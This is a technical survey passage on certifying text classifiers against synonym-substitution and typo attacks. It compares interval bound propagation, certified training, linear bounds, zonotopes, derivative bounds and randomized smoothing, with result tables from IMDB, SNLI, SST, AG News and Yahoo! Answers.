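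Zhou and colleagues write that minimising the error at these points can guarantee robustness "with high probability", but they do not derive such a probability, and they state that their method provides no certified lower bounds. Ye and colleagues show with SAFER that random sampling can provide a certificate, but this requires a proof of how much a substitution can change the distribution of the samples.

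Even with a perfect search during training, a low loss on the training texts wouldn't prove that the classifier is robust on a new text. Certified training has the same limitation, so each test text needs its own IBP run to be certified. Training only makes that run more likely to succeed. IBP can run on any network if there are rules for all its operations, but without certified training the bounds are usually too loose to certify much.

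ASCC and Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble need no such rules, so they also work with BERT. Both papers report higher accuracy under attack than certified training achieves. For a CNN on IMDB under the genetic attack, ASCC reached 78.2%, compared with 75.0% for the certified training method of Jia and colleagues. But 78.2% is only an upper limit on ASCC's robust accuracy, whereas the certified network also has a proven lower limit of 74.2%.

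## Certified results on sentiment and entailment, and the accuracy they cost

With certified training, Jia and colleagues proved robustness for most test examples on both IMDB and SNLI, whereas IBP had certified almost none for normally trained networks. But certified training lowered accuracy on ordinary text. Their best IMDB classifier, a CNN, has a certified accuracy of 74.2%. Its clean accuracy is 81%, compared with 89% for the same architecture after normal training.

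### The results of Jia and colleagues

Jia and colleagues trained three architectures on IMDB and two on SNLI. They trained each in three ways, normally, with data augmentation and with certified training, using the same hyperparameters for all three. The genetic attack ran for 40 generations, twice as many as in its original version, and could change any number of words. Because the attack is slow on long texts, they tested on only 1,000 randomly chosen IMDB reviews, but on all 9,824 SNLI test pairs.

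| Classifier | Augmentation, under attack | Augmentation, certified | Certified training, under attack | Certified training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, IMDB | 34.6% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CNN, IMDB | 35.2% | 0.3% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 33.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Bag of words, SNLI | 68.5% | 7.7% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Decomposable attention, SNLI | 70.8% | 1.4% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

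A classifier that gives every text the same label is perfectly robust, so it is a useful baseline for the certified figures. Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so its certified accuracy there is about 50%. The LSTM is only 13 percentage points above this baseline, and the CNN is 24 points above it. SNLI has three classes of roughly equal size, so the baseline is right about a third of the time, and 72.7% is a stronger result on SNLI than it would be on IMDB.

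Two versions of the paper by Jia and colleagues report different baseline accuracies under attack on IMDB. The preprint's abstract gives 8% for normal training and 35% for augmentation, which match the CNN's 7.9% and 35.2% in its tables. The abstract on the ACL Anthology, which hosts the conference version, gives 12% and 41%. Both abstracts give 75% for certified training, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main result. The table above follows the preprint.

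Certified training also changed which reviews the attack could get misclassified. Jia and colleagues looked at development reviews that a CNN classified correctly until the attack altered them. Before the attack, the normally trained CNN had given the correct class a probability above 70% in 92% of these cases, and the CNN trained with augmentation had done so in 87%. After certified training, the figure was 14%. The remaining failures are therefore mostly reviews the classifier was already unsure about, so low confidence is a useful warning sign.

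### Dividing up the errors

A classifier's clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy divide the test examples into four groups. Of every 100 IMDB reviews, the CNN with certified training misclassifies about 19 in their original form. It classifies another 6 or so correctly, but the attack finds a variant of each that it gets wrong. For another 0.8, the attack finds no such variant, but the proof can't rule one out. The remaining 74.2 are certified. The first two numbers are approximate because Jia and colleagues round their clean accuracies and don't state which test reviews they used to measure them.

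| Classifier and training | Wrong on the original text | Wrong after the attack | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB, normal | 11% | 81% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| CNN, IMDB, certified | 19% | 6% | 0.8% | 74.2% |
| Bag of words, SNLI, normal | 17% | 43% | 38.2% | 2.3% |
| Bag of words, SNLI, certified | 21% | 4% | 2.3% | 72.7% |

Clean errors are mistakes on the original text, so neither a better attack nor a better proof can remove them. If the attack has found a misclassified variant, no sound method can certify the example, and only a different classifier could help. Tighter bounds at test time could help only with the undecided cases. For the certified CNN, these are eight of 1,000 reviews, so even an exact solver could raise its certified accuracy from 74.2% to at most 75.0%.

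IBP's looseness at test time therefore explains almost none of the gap between 74.2% and 100%. The looseness may still matter during training, because the network has to learn weights that keep IBP's bounds tight, and those weights may classify reviews less accurately.

Whether certified training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker alters a share p of the reviews and all errors are equally bad. The normally trained CNN's accuracy is then about 89 − 81p percent, and the certified one's is at least 81 − 7p percent. These two figures are equal when p is about 11%. If attacks are rarer than that, the normally trained CNN makes fewer errors overall, though nobody can say in advance which of its answers an attacker could change.

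The sample of 1,000 reviews also limits the precision of these figures. A certified accuracy of 74.2% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 points for the SNLI figures. The effect appears in the results of Wang and colleagues, who report a certified accuracy of 76.73% for IBP training on IMDB but an accuracy under attack of 74.90%, which would be impossible on the same examples. They probably ran the attack on a random sample of 1,000 reviews and computed the certificates for a larger set.

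### Long reviews and short hypotheses

Under attack, the best classifier trained with augmentation was about 40 points less accurate than the best one with certified training on IMDB, but only about four points less accurate on SNLI. SNLI hypotheses are much shorter than IMDB reviews, so a few random variants cover a much larger share of the possible synonym combinations.

However, the SNLI result may overstate the benefit of augmentation. The robust accuracy of the augmented attention model could be anywhere between 1.4%, the share IBP certifies, and 70.8%, its accuracy under an attack that may have missed errors. An exhaustive check could determine whether the model is robust on many of the hypotheses, since a typical hypothesis has at most 43 million variants.

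Certified training also reduced clean accuracy less on SNLI than on IMDB. The bag-of-words model fell from 83% to 79% on SNLI, half the drop of the IMDB CNN. SNLI's shorter texts are a plausible reason, but the architectures and tasks also differ. Jia and colleagues also used a smaller weight on the worst-case loss for SNLI (0.5 instead of 0.8), which could account for part of the difference.

### Sentences with few enough variants to check

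Huang and colleagues limited the attacker to three synonym swaps in SST's short sentences, which made it feasible to check every variant. They also trained character-level classifiers on SST and AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, and attacked them with keyboard typos. The figures below from exhaustive checks are exact robust accuracies under these attack limits.

| Training | SST, 3 synonyms: clean | exhaustive | SST, 3 typos: clean | exhaustive | AG News, 2 typos: clean | exhaustive |
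|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8% | 69.8% | 79.8% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Augmentation | 85.4% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.0% | 74.6% | 79.0% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 81.6% |
| Certified | 81.7% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

Certified training gives the highest robust accuracy in all three experiments, but its advantage is small for synonyms. Its robust accuracy there is 1.9 points higher than that of adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. An exhaustive check is also a proof, so it can give the adversarially trained network a guarantee for 74.6% of the test sentences, but it takes up to 5,136 forward passes per sentence, while IBP needs only two.

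With three typos, a sentence can have more than a million variants. In this setting, certified training gains 47.3 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training and loses 4.8 points of clean accuracy.

More variants don't always mean a larger loss of clean accuracy. On AG News, where two typos give up to 260,282 variants, certified training lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points compared with normal training. On SST, with at most 5,136 variants, the loss was 3.1 points. News articles are longer than SST's single sentences from film reviews, so perhaps their topic is still clear from the rest of the text when two characters change.

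### More classes and later experiments

Bouri and Saoud include IBP training among the baselines for their method. They test a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which processes the text in both directions, on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions and answers in ten topic classes. The table compares IBP training with ASCC, the adversarial training method that uses gradients to search the convex hull. Accuracy under attack is the lowest of the three accuracies measured under the genetic attack, PWWS and PSO.

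| Classifier | Normal, clean | IBP, clean | IBP, under attack | ASCC, clean | ASCC, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 89.7% | 81.7% | 75.9% | 84.8% | 74.0% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.1% | 77.6% | 67.5% | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 72.6% | 63.1% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 58.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 74.7% | 54.3% | 47.0% | 70.7% | 61.7% |

The table shows that the loss of clean accuracy can be far larger than on IMDB. On Yahoo! Answers it is 9.5 points for the CNN and 20.4 points for the BiLSTM. With ten classes, a certificate requires the lower limit of the correct logit to exceed the upper limits of nine other logits instead of one, which may force training to make all the intervals narrower. In the BiLSTM, looseness in the intervals can also accumulate from word to word. None of the figures in the table is a certified accuracy, so they don't show how much IBP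 could prove.

IBP training slightly outperforms ASCC under attack only for the CNN on IMDB, the setting closest to that of Jia and colleagues' best result. In the other three rows, ASCC is ahead on both measures, by almost 15 points under attack for the BiLSTM on Yahoo! Answers. ASCC has no certificates, so the three attacks may have missed some of its errors, but it would be less robust than IBP there only if they had missed errors on at least 14.7% of the test texts.

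Wang and colleagues report higher certified figures for IMDB than those from 2019, at 76.73% with IBP training alone and 84.78% when they also trained the word vectors to make the boxes small. But they list Jia and colleagues' original CNN at 67.83%, well below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues report. The two papers probably measure robustness to different sets of substitutes. Wang and colleagues describe no language-model filter, and without one the attacker has more substitutes at test time.

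### Substitutes that blur the label

One explanation for the accuracy loss is that some substitutes change a review's meaning. In a positive review from the appendix to Jia and colleagues' paper, "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" becomes "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie", and later "incredible" becomes "unthinkable". In the negative reviews, "bad" becomes "wicked" and "lackluster" becomes "puny". Most readers could probably still guess the original sentiment, but the altered text gives weaker evidence for it.

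A robust classifier has to rely on weaker evidence even when nobody attacks. If "stars" may replace "shines", the classifier can't use the difference between them, although "shines" is praise and "stars" merely states a fact. Jia and colleagues train against all neighbours, including those the language model would exclude at test time, so their classifiers learn to ignore more distinctions than they need to for the test.

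If two texts with different correct labels share a variant, no classifier can be right on every variant of both, because it can give the shared variant only one label. This should practically never happen with full IMDB reviews, since the two reviews would need the same number of words, and the words at each position would have to share a substitute. A large enough network could therefore, in principle, classify every training review and all its variants correctly.

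Surprisingly, the certified CNN's clean accuracy was only 86% on its training reviews, below the 89% that the normally trained CNN reached on test reviews. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the substitutions may add a lot of noise to the training data, but say a large enough model should still be able to fit it.

Results from other training methods also suggest that the substitutes cause only part of the accuracy loss. On SST, Huang and colleagues trained networks adversarially against the same synonyms and raised robust accuracy by almost five points without losing clean accuracy. On IMDB, Bouri and Saoud found that a CNN lost 4.9 points of clean accuracy with ASCC and 8.0 with IBP, while accuracy under attack was similar. If ASCC's accuracy under attack is close to its true robust accuracy, about three of IBP's eight points come from something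 specific to IBP training. The other five may come from the substitutes or from difficulties that the two methods share.

### What tight bounds rule out

IBP training can also lower accuracy by restricting which functions a network can learn. Suppose a bag-of-words model represents each word as one number and averages these numbers over a review. With all the allowed substitutes, the average lies between 0.5 and 0.9 for a positive review and between 0.2 and 0.6 for a negative one. Both intervals contain 0.55, and the later layers can give that value only one label, so IBP can't certify both reviews, however large those layers are.

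Long texts make such overlaps more likely. The averages of two reviews with hundreds of words tend to be close, because both reviews contain many of the same common words. The interval doesn't narrow to match, since its width is the average of the widths for the individual words. The CNN of Jia and colleagues also averages over positions, after its convolution. This might be one reason a deeper network didn't fit the training data better, though they didn't test this.

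Mao and colleagues give a more general argument, developed for images. IBP is exact only if the signs of a network's weights satisfy strict conditions. For example, if two linear layers with no zero weights turn features a and b into the outputs a + b and a − b, IBP's bounds cannot be exact, because exactness requires all four coefficients to be positive if three of them are. Training a network to keep its bounds tight therefore discourages such combinations, even when they would be useful for classification. Mao and colleagues call this strong regularisation, meaning a restriction on how freely the network can fit its data, and offer it as the explanation for the lower accuracy.

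Their experiments with image classifiers support this. IBP training made the bounds almost exact. Training without IBP hardly tightened them and gave higher clean accuracy but less robustness. Some newer methods run IBP on only a small part of the allowed region during training. The resulting loss is not a guaranteed upper limit, so a separate verifier has to certify the network afterwards. These methods tightened the bounds less than full IBP did and performed better overall, so full IBP training seems to restrict networks more than robustness requires.

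Mao and colleagues also found that wider networks had higher certified accuracy, but deeper ones did not. Jia and colleagues found that neither change improved training accuracy. The two findings use different measures and data, so width may still help certified accuracy on text.

Mirman and colleagues see their theorems as an explanation for a similar gap on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In 2021, the best certified accuracy there was about 60%, while ordinary classifiers exceeded 95%. Robust classifiers exist for their artificial datasets, so the obstacle is the requirement that interval analysis can prove the robustness. They also cite earlier theorems that networks with two hidden layers can approximate a very wide range of functions and still be suitable for interval analysis. These are compatible with the new theorems because the one that covers small regions applies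 only to networks with one hidden layer, and the one for networks of any depth requires proofs for regions that come arbitrarily close to the neighbouring class. Neither new theorem gives an estimate of the accuracy loss on real data such as IMDB or SNLI.

### Hard optimisation

Even if good weights exist, gradient descent may fail to find them. The effect of the training schedule on certified accuracy suggests this. Letting the boxes grow gradually raised the CNN's certified accuracy by about five points with the same architecture and bounds. Wang and colleagues got a larger gain by training the same simple CNN with their own schedule, reaching 76.00%, compared with the 67.83% they list for the original. They lowered the learning rate gradually instead of stopping early, put all the weight on the worst-case loss by the end, and kept more of the vocabulary. The larger vocabulary accounts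 for little of the gain, because it changed a similar CNN's result by only 0.6 points.

Using tighter bounds during training can make optimisation harder. Mao and colleagues note that IBP training consistently gives better results than training with more precise bounds, and cite theoretical work that attributes this to the harder optimisation problems those bounds create. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) also reports that IBP can outperform more complicated methods, and that most effective certified defences use it at least in part. Both papers are mainly about images. For text, the effects of loose bounds and difficult optimisation are hard to separate, because replacing IBP with a more precise method changes both.

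The trade-off can be adjusted through κ, the weight of the worst-case loss. Jia and colleagues trained IMDB CNNs with final values of κ between 0.01 and 1, and found that higher accuracy under attack came with somewhat lower clean accuracy. Augmentation with up to 64 variants per review produced much less robust models. They plotted accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy because IBP's bounds can be loose for networks trained without IBP, such as the augmented ones. The results confirm that the two parts of the training objective compete, but not whether the substitutes, the bounds or the optimiser are the cause.

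The word vectors of Wang and colleagues are the best evidence that much of the original accuracy loss was avoidable. Clean accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy on the same examples, so their best IMDB network, with a certified accuracy of 84.78%, must classify at least that share of unaltered reviews correctly. With the smaller vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, clean accuracy is at least 82.40%. Both lower bounds are above the 81% clean accuracy of the 2019 CNN, even though Wang and colleagues still used IBP for training and certification. A normally trained CNN reaches 89%, so the remaining loss is at most about four points with the larger vocabulary and seven with the smaller one.

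## Certifying deeper models by linear bounds, derivative bounds and smoothing

IBP does not track how each value depends on the input, so its intervals widen from layer to layer. Linear bounds and zonotopes track this dependence, while derivative bounds limit how fast the output can change. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and takes a vote over its predictions on many random versions of a text.

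### Two lines instead of two numbers

A linear bound encloses a value between two linear functions of the input. Take y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with x in [0, 3], for which IBP gave [−2, 3] although the true range is [0, 1]. The first term equals x, because x is never negative here. The second term stays at 0 until x = 1 and then rises to 2 at x = 3, so it lies between two straight lines:

x − 1 ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ (2/3)x

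Subtracting the upper line from x gives a lower bound on y, and subtracting the lower line gives an upper bound:

x/3 = x − (2/3)x ≤ y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1

Since x/3 is never negative on this interval, y lies in [0, 1], and this range is exact. The x in one term cancels against the x in the other.

For any ReLU whose input z ranges from a negative ℓ to a positive u, the upper line is u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). The lower line can be any αz with α between 0 and 1, and the choice of α affects how tight the final bound is. With α = 0 in the example, the upper bound on y would be x, which reaches 3. But the lower line x − 1 falls to −1 at x = 0, whereas IBP gives a lower bound of 0 there because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. For a single value, linear bounds can therefore be looser than IBP.

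Attention also needs bounds on the product of two uncertain values. Since (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ) cannot be negative, multiplying it out gives a linear lower bound, and (x − ℓₓ)(uᵧ − y) gives an upper bound in the same way:

ℓᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓℓᵧ ≤ xy ≤ uᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓuᵧ

### From the logit back to the words

Researchers first derived such bounds by hand for each architecture. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated this for any network, much as deep learning software does for gradients. Its backward mode starts at the output and replaces each value with a linear bound in terms of earlier values, until only the word vectors remain. For a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower bound where a value's coefficient is positive and the upper bound where it is negative.

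The method needs limits on the input of every nonlinear operation to draw these lines. Running the backward procedure for each operation would be slow, so a faster variant takes the limits from IBP and uses linear bounds only for the output.

The "great film" classifier from the chapter on IBP shows what this variant gains. Its logit is s = 2h₁ − h₂. According to IBP, the input of h₁ lies in [0.5, 1.1], so h₁ equals 2v₁ − v₂ exactly. The input of h₂ lies in [−0.1, 0.5], so h₂ is at most (5/6)(−v₁ + 2v₂ + 0.1). Together these give

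s ≥ (29/6)v₁ − (11/3)v₂ − 1/12.

The vector v is the average of the two word vectors, so each word contributes separately to this bound. "Great" contributes 2.05 and "superb" 1.20, while "film" contributes −0.25 and "movie" −0.13. "Superb film" has the smallest total, 0.87 after subtracting 1/12. The true minimum is 0.9, and IBP's lower bound was 0.5. If the last layer also subtracted 0.7, IBP could no longer certify the text, but the linear bound still could.

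In this example, the whole gain comes from evaluating the linear function at real word vectors in the last step. Minimising the same function over the box for v would give 0.5 again.

### Counting the swaps

A linear bound can easily account for a substitution budget because the words' contributions add up. For each position, we compute how much the most harmful substitute lowers the bound. For example, if the bound on the margin is 0.8 for the original text, the most harmful swaps at four positions might lower it by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05.

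| Swaps allowed | Largest total drop | Lower bound on the margin | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | yes |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0 | no |
| No limit | 0.85 | −0.05 | no |

Xu and colleagues compute the minimum by dynamic programming, which builds the answer up one word at a time. Let g(i, j) be the smallest value of the bound's first i contributions when the attacker has replaced j of those words. Then

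g(i, j) = min( g(i−1, j) + contribution of the original word, g(i−1, j−1) + smallest contribution of a substitute ).

The starting value includes the constant term of the bound. After all n words, the result is the smallest g(n, j) with j ≤ δ. Sorting the drops and subtracting the δ largest positive ones gives the same number.

This step considers only real substitutes, without using boxes or the stretched simplex of Huang and colleagues. However, the linear bounds may be less precise. If IBP is used to bound the hidden layers, those bounds assume that every word can change, so the substitution budget tightens only the final step.

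### LSTMs and transformers on short sentences

Xu and colleagues tested their bounds on the two-class SST with budgets of up to six replaced words. The substitutes came from synonym lists and were checked with a language model. The table shows certified accuracy for different budgets. "Linear" means linear bounds in every layer, and "IBP + linear" is the variant that needs less computation. The certified networks were trained with a budget of six, and their figures are averages over five runs.

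| Network and training | Bounds | Clean | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 6 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normal | IBP | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM, normal | Linear | 84.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, normal | IBP | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer, normal | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 51.2% | 38.7% |
| LSTM, certified | IBP | 79.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LSTM, certified | IBP + linear | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
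| Transformer, certified | IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, certified | IBP + linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

Linear bounds help most with the normally trained transformer, where they certify 65.0% of the sentences for one swap, while IBP certifies almost none. With six swaps they certify only 38.7%, less than the roughly 50% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Linear bounds don't help at all with the normally trained LSTM, possibly because an LSTM applies a new set of products and activation functions for every word, so the errors in the linear bounds can build up along the sentence.

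After certified training, the choice of bounds hardly matters. Linear bounds add 0.8 percentage points for the transformer and 0.4 for the LSTM, where the gain is well within the variation between runs.

The budget also has almost no effect on the trained networks. IBP's figures are the same for every budget because its boxes ignore the budget, but with linear bounds, too, the transformer's certified accuracy is the same for one swap as for six. Xu and colleagues also tried a training schedule that concentrates on a budget of one. Compared with their usual schedule for that budget, it raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 78.5% to 79.2% but lowered its certified accuracy from 77.1% to 73.9% for six swaps and from 77.3% to 77.0% for one. Training for a weaker attacker therefore brought little benefit on these short sentences.

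Linear bounds take more computation than IBP, especially with many classes, because the margin over each other class must be bounded separately. Xu and colleagues reduce the computation with "loss fusion", which treats the training loss as the network's output and so needs only one bound. On a ten-class image dataset, an epoch for one CNN took 12 seconds with normal training, 22 with IBP, 56 with linear bounds, and 33 with linear bounds and loss fusion. SST has only two classes, so loss fusion helps less there than it would on a dataset with more classes, such as Yahoo! Answers.

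### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a region defined by a centre and a list of directions called generators. It contains every point reached from the centre by moving along each generator by between −1 and 1 times its length (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). The idea came from the verification of systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour, and according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Gehr and colleagues were the first to use it for neural networks, in 2018.

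For the three synonyms at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), a zonotope with centre (1, 1) and the single generator (1, 1) is the line segment between the outer two, so it has none of the empty corners that made the box fail. With more synonyms in less convenient positions, a zonotope usually also has to include extra points.

Linear layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly, and values that depend on the same word share its generators, so their changes can cancel. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative needs an extra generator to cover the gap between two parallel lines. In the example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), these lines are (2/3)(x − 1) and (2/3)x, and the resulting interval is [0, 5/3], which is much tighter than IBP's [−2, 3] but looser than the [0, 1] from two lines with different slopes. For "great film", zonotopes give the exact minimum of 0.9, because each word and its only substitute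 form a line segment, and neither ReLU's input can change sign over these segments.

The number of generators grows with the number of uncertain operations, so verifiers discard or merge some of them to save time, which loosens the bounds. Bonaert and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in 2021 with DeepT, a verifier that also handles synonym substitution.

These methods can still fail on deeper models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about a transformer's internal workings from a single input to a small region around it. On a four-layer artificial transformer, passing a zonotope-like region through the model layer by layer certified 12.5% of cases at layer 2 and none at layer 3, for input changes of at most 0.005. When the limit was raised to 0.01, it certified no cases at either layer.

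A different construction recovered all these cases. It approximates the whole stack of layers by one linear function around the input, so errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. However, it estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points, which may miss the largest error, so the estimate is weaker than a proven upper limit. The experiment also used small numerical changes to the input, and synonyms can be much further apart.

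### Limits on the derivatives

Another approach is to ask how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the input. Bouri and Saoud call their version the Growth Bound Matrix (GBM). Let Fᵢ be the i-th output of a network, or of a part of one. The matrix M contains an upper limit on each partial derivative:

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ everywhere in the region under consideration

If the input changes by δⱼ in coordinate j, the mean value theorem says that the change in Fᵢ equals the sum of the δⱼ times the derivatives at some point between the old and the new input. Replacing each derivative by its limit gives

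|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

The region must include the straight line between the two inputs.

Suppose F computes the logits, and let dⱼ be the largest distance by which any allowed substitute can move coordinate j. At worst, the correct logit falls by its full limit while a rival's logit rises by its own. The label y is therefore certified if

z(y, x) − z(c, x) > Σⱼ (M_yⱼ + M_cⱼ) dⱼ for every c ≠ y.

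For "great film", the logit's derivatives with respect to the average vector are at most 5 and 4 in absolute value. Each word makes up half of the average, so the limits for one word's vector are 2.5 and 2. Each swap moves both coordinates by 0.2, which can lower the logit by at most 0.9. The original logit is 1.8, so one swap is safe. With two swaps, the lower bound on the logit is 0, so this method cannot certify the prediction, although IBP can. Replacing "film" with "movie" actually raises the logit by 0.1, but the inequality uses only absolute values and so treats every change as a decrease.

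The inequality also gives a loose bound on long texts for CNNs with max-over-time pooling. Suppose each swapped word can change a filter's output by at most 0.01. The output on a window of five words then changes by at most 0.05, and so does the maximum over all windows. The inequality adds up the effects of every word, because any of them could be in the window with the largest value, so its bound for a 229-word review is 2.29.

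Bouri and Saoud use M mainly in training. They add the sum of its entries to the loss, which encourages the network to react less to small changes in its input. An epoch for a BiLSTM on IMDB took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP. The sum fell from 96.50 to 45.33, which makes the network less sensitive. But whether a label is safe depends on M relative to the margin, and halving all the logits would halve both without making any label safer.

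In these experiments, M also doesn't cover the whole path from the words to the logits. For the BiLSTM, Bouri and Saoud compute it only for the last step in each direction, where the forward pass reads the final word and the backward pass reads the first. All other words affect these steps through the state, and nothing limits how much a swap in the middle of the text can change that state. Multiplying the limits of successive steps would cover the whole path, but if each step could enlarge a change by 5%, the combined limit would allow it to grow about 17,000-fold over 200 words.

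The same gap appears in their experiments with BERT. When BERT's output vectors are the input to a BiLSTM or CNN, M starts after BERT, so a certificate would also need a limit on how much a swap can change those vectors.

### Adding the second derivatives

The Smooth Growth Bound Tensor (S-GBT) of Bouri and colleagues also limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. With Tᵢⱼₖ as the limit on |∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ|, their inequality is

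|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

As before, a label is certified if the margin exceeds the sum of these limits for the two logits. For the same network, the new limit can never be tighter than the GBM limit, because it equals the GBM limit plus a term that is never negative. Bouri and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as tighter certified robustness.

Second derivatives can give tighter limits if the first term uses the derivative at x instead of the largest one in the region. For example, if F(x) = x² on [0, 1] and x increases from 0 to 0.1, F changes by 0.01. M is 2, so the GBM limit is 0.2, and the S-GBT limit is 0.21. The derivative at x = 0 is 0, so using it would leave only the second term, 0.01, which equals the true change.

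Bouri and colleagues begin their proof with the actual derivative and then replace it with M. Keeping the derivative would require a smooth network, and their CNN uses max pooling, whose derivative jumps when a different window gives the largest value. They suggest average pooling as an alternative. The second term can still be useful in training, where it favours networks whose sensitivity changes slowly.

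### Accuracies under attack reported as certified

Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points higher than IBP. This figure is their BiLSTM's accuracy under the PSO attack. Their experiments measure only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so they don't show that the inequality certifies any text.

PSO is also the weakest of the three attacks against these networks. Under PWWS, the BiLSTM's accuracy is 76.8%. GBM is still a competitive empirical defence. On IMDB, its CNN is less than one point more accurate than IBP's under PWWS and the genetic attack, but 8.4 points more accurate under PSO. The clean accuracy of GBM's CNN is 90.2%, compared with 81.7% for IBP's.

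Bouri and colleagues report an even higher "certified" figure for S-GBT, 90.7% for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers. This is again accuracy under PSO. It can exceed the network's clean accuracy of 63.3% because it is measured only on texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. If the sample is representative, the network withstands the attack on 0.633 · 0.907, or about 57%, of all texts.

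The GBM paper drew its 1,000 test texts at random, apparently without this condition, and the S-GBT paper reprints the GBM figures for comparison. In the table, "under attack" means the lowest accuracy under PWWS, PSO and the genetic attack. The last column multiplies S-GBT's figure by its clean accuracy to put both methods on the same scale.

| Classifier | GBM, clean | GBM, under attack | S-GBT, clean | S-GBT, under attack, as reported | S-GBT, under attack, share of all texts |
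|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 90.2% | 76.3% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.6% | 76.8% | 88.4% | 85.6% | 75.7% |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 72.8% | 66.1% | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 73.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 87.5% | 58.1% |

On this scale, S-GBT scores below GBM in every row. The reported improvement of 23.4 points under PSO for the CNN on Yahoo! Answers becomes a loss of about ten points. The IMDB results under PWWS are also inconsistent. The main table gives 86.1% for the BiLSTM and 80.3% for the CNN, but the discussion of the training settings gives best results of 82.0% for the BiLSTM and 86.1% for the CNN.

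### Voting on random versions of a text

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on the network's internal values. Ye and colleagues draw many random rewordings of a text, run the classifier on each and average the outputs. The certificate depends on how much the random rewordings of the original text overlap with those of the altered text. Suppose the method draws each word evenly from a list of ten, and the lists of two synonyms share nine words. A swap then affects at most 10% of the draws at its position, and five swaps leave at least 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the random texts unaffected. No class can lose more than 41 percentage points of the vote, so a class with over 91% keeps its majority. This argument works for any classifier, including BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) lists IBP's result for BERT as not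 available because the intervals become too loose. The smoothing guarantee is statistical, since the method estimates the vote from a sample, and it holds for the majority vote, not for the underlying classifier's answer to a single text.

Zhao and colleagues combine smoothing with IBP in a method called CISS. A shallow CNN first turns the text into a vector, and IBP computes the largest distance R̂ by which any allowed substitution can move it. The method then adds random Gaussian noise to this vector many times, and a network containing BERT votes on the results. If the leading class has a vote share of at least p, where p is above one half, it keeps its majority as long as the vector moves by no more than

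R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The text is certified if R̂ ≤ R. For σ = 1, a vote share of 90% allows a distance of 1.28, and 97.5% allows 1.96. IBP is needed only for the shallow CNN, so BERT's depth doesn't loosen the intervals.

For each text, CISS uses 50 noisy copies to find the leading class and another 30,000 to estimate its vote share, whereas IBP uses two forward passes. The probability of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per text.

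With the substitution table of Jia and colleagues but no language model filter, Zhao and colleagues certify 76.45% of IMDB reviews, compared with 69.20% for the method of Ye and colleagues and 68.60% for a CNN with IBP. On Yelp, the respective figures are 90.58%, 80.63% and 83.81%. Smoothing extends certificates to BERT, but BERT is not necessary for high certified accuracy. The small CNN that Wang and colleagues trained with EIBC and IBP has a higher certified accuracy than the smoothed BERT models on both datasets. The two papers probably use similar substitution sets, since their IMDB results for the original IBP method differ by less than one point.

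## Balls in embedding space as a threat model

Most of the certificates described so far begin with a list of allowed words. Another threat model does without the list and lets the attacker move a word's vector to any point within a distance r, whether or not a word lies there. The allowed points form a ball around the original vector:

Ball(xᵢ, r) = { v : ‖v − φ(xᵢ)‖ₚ ≤ r }

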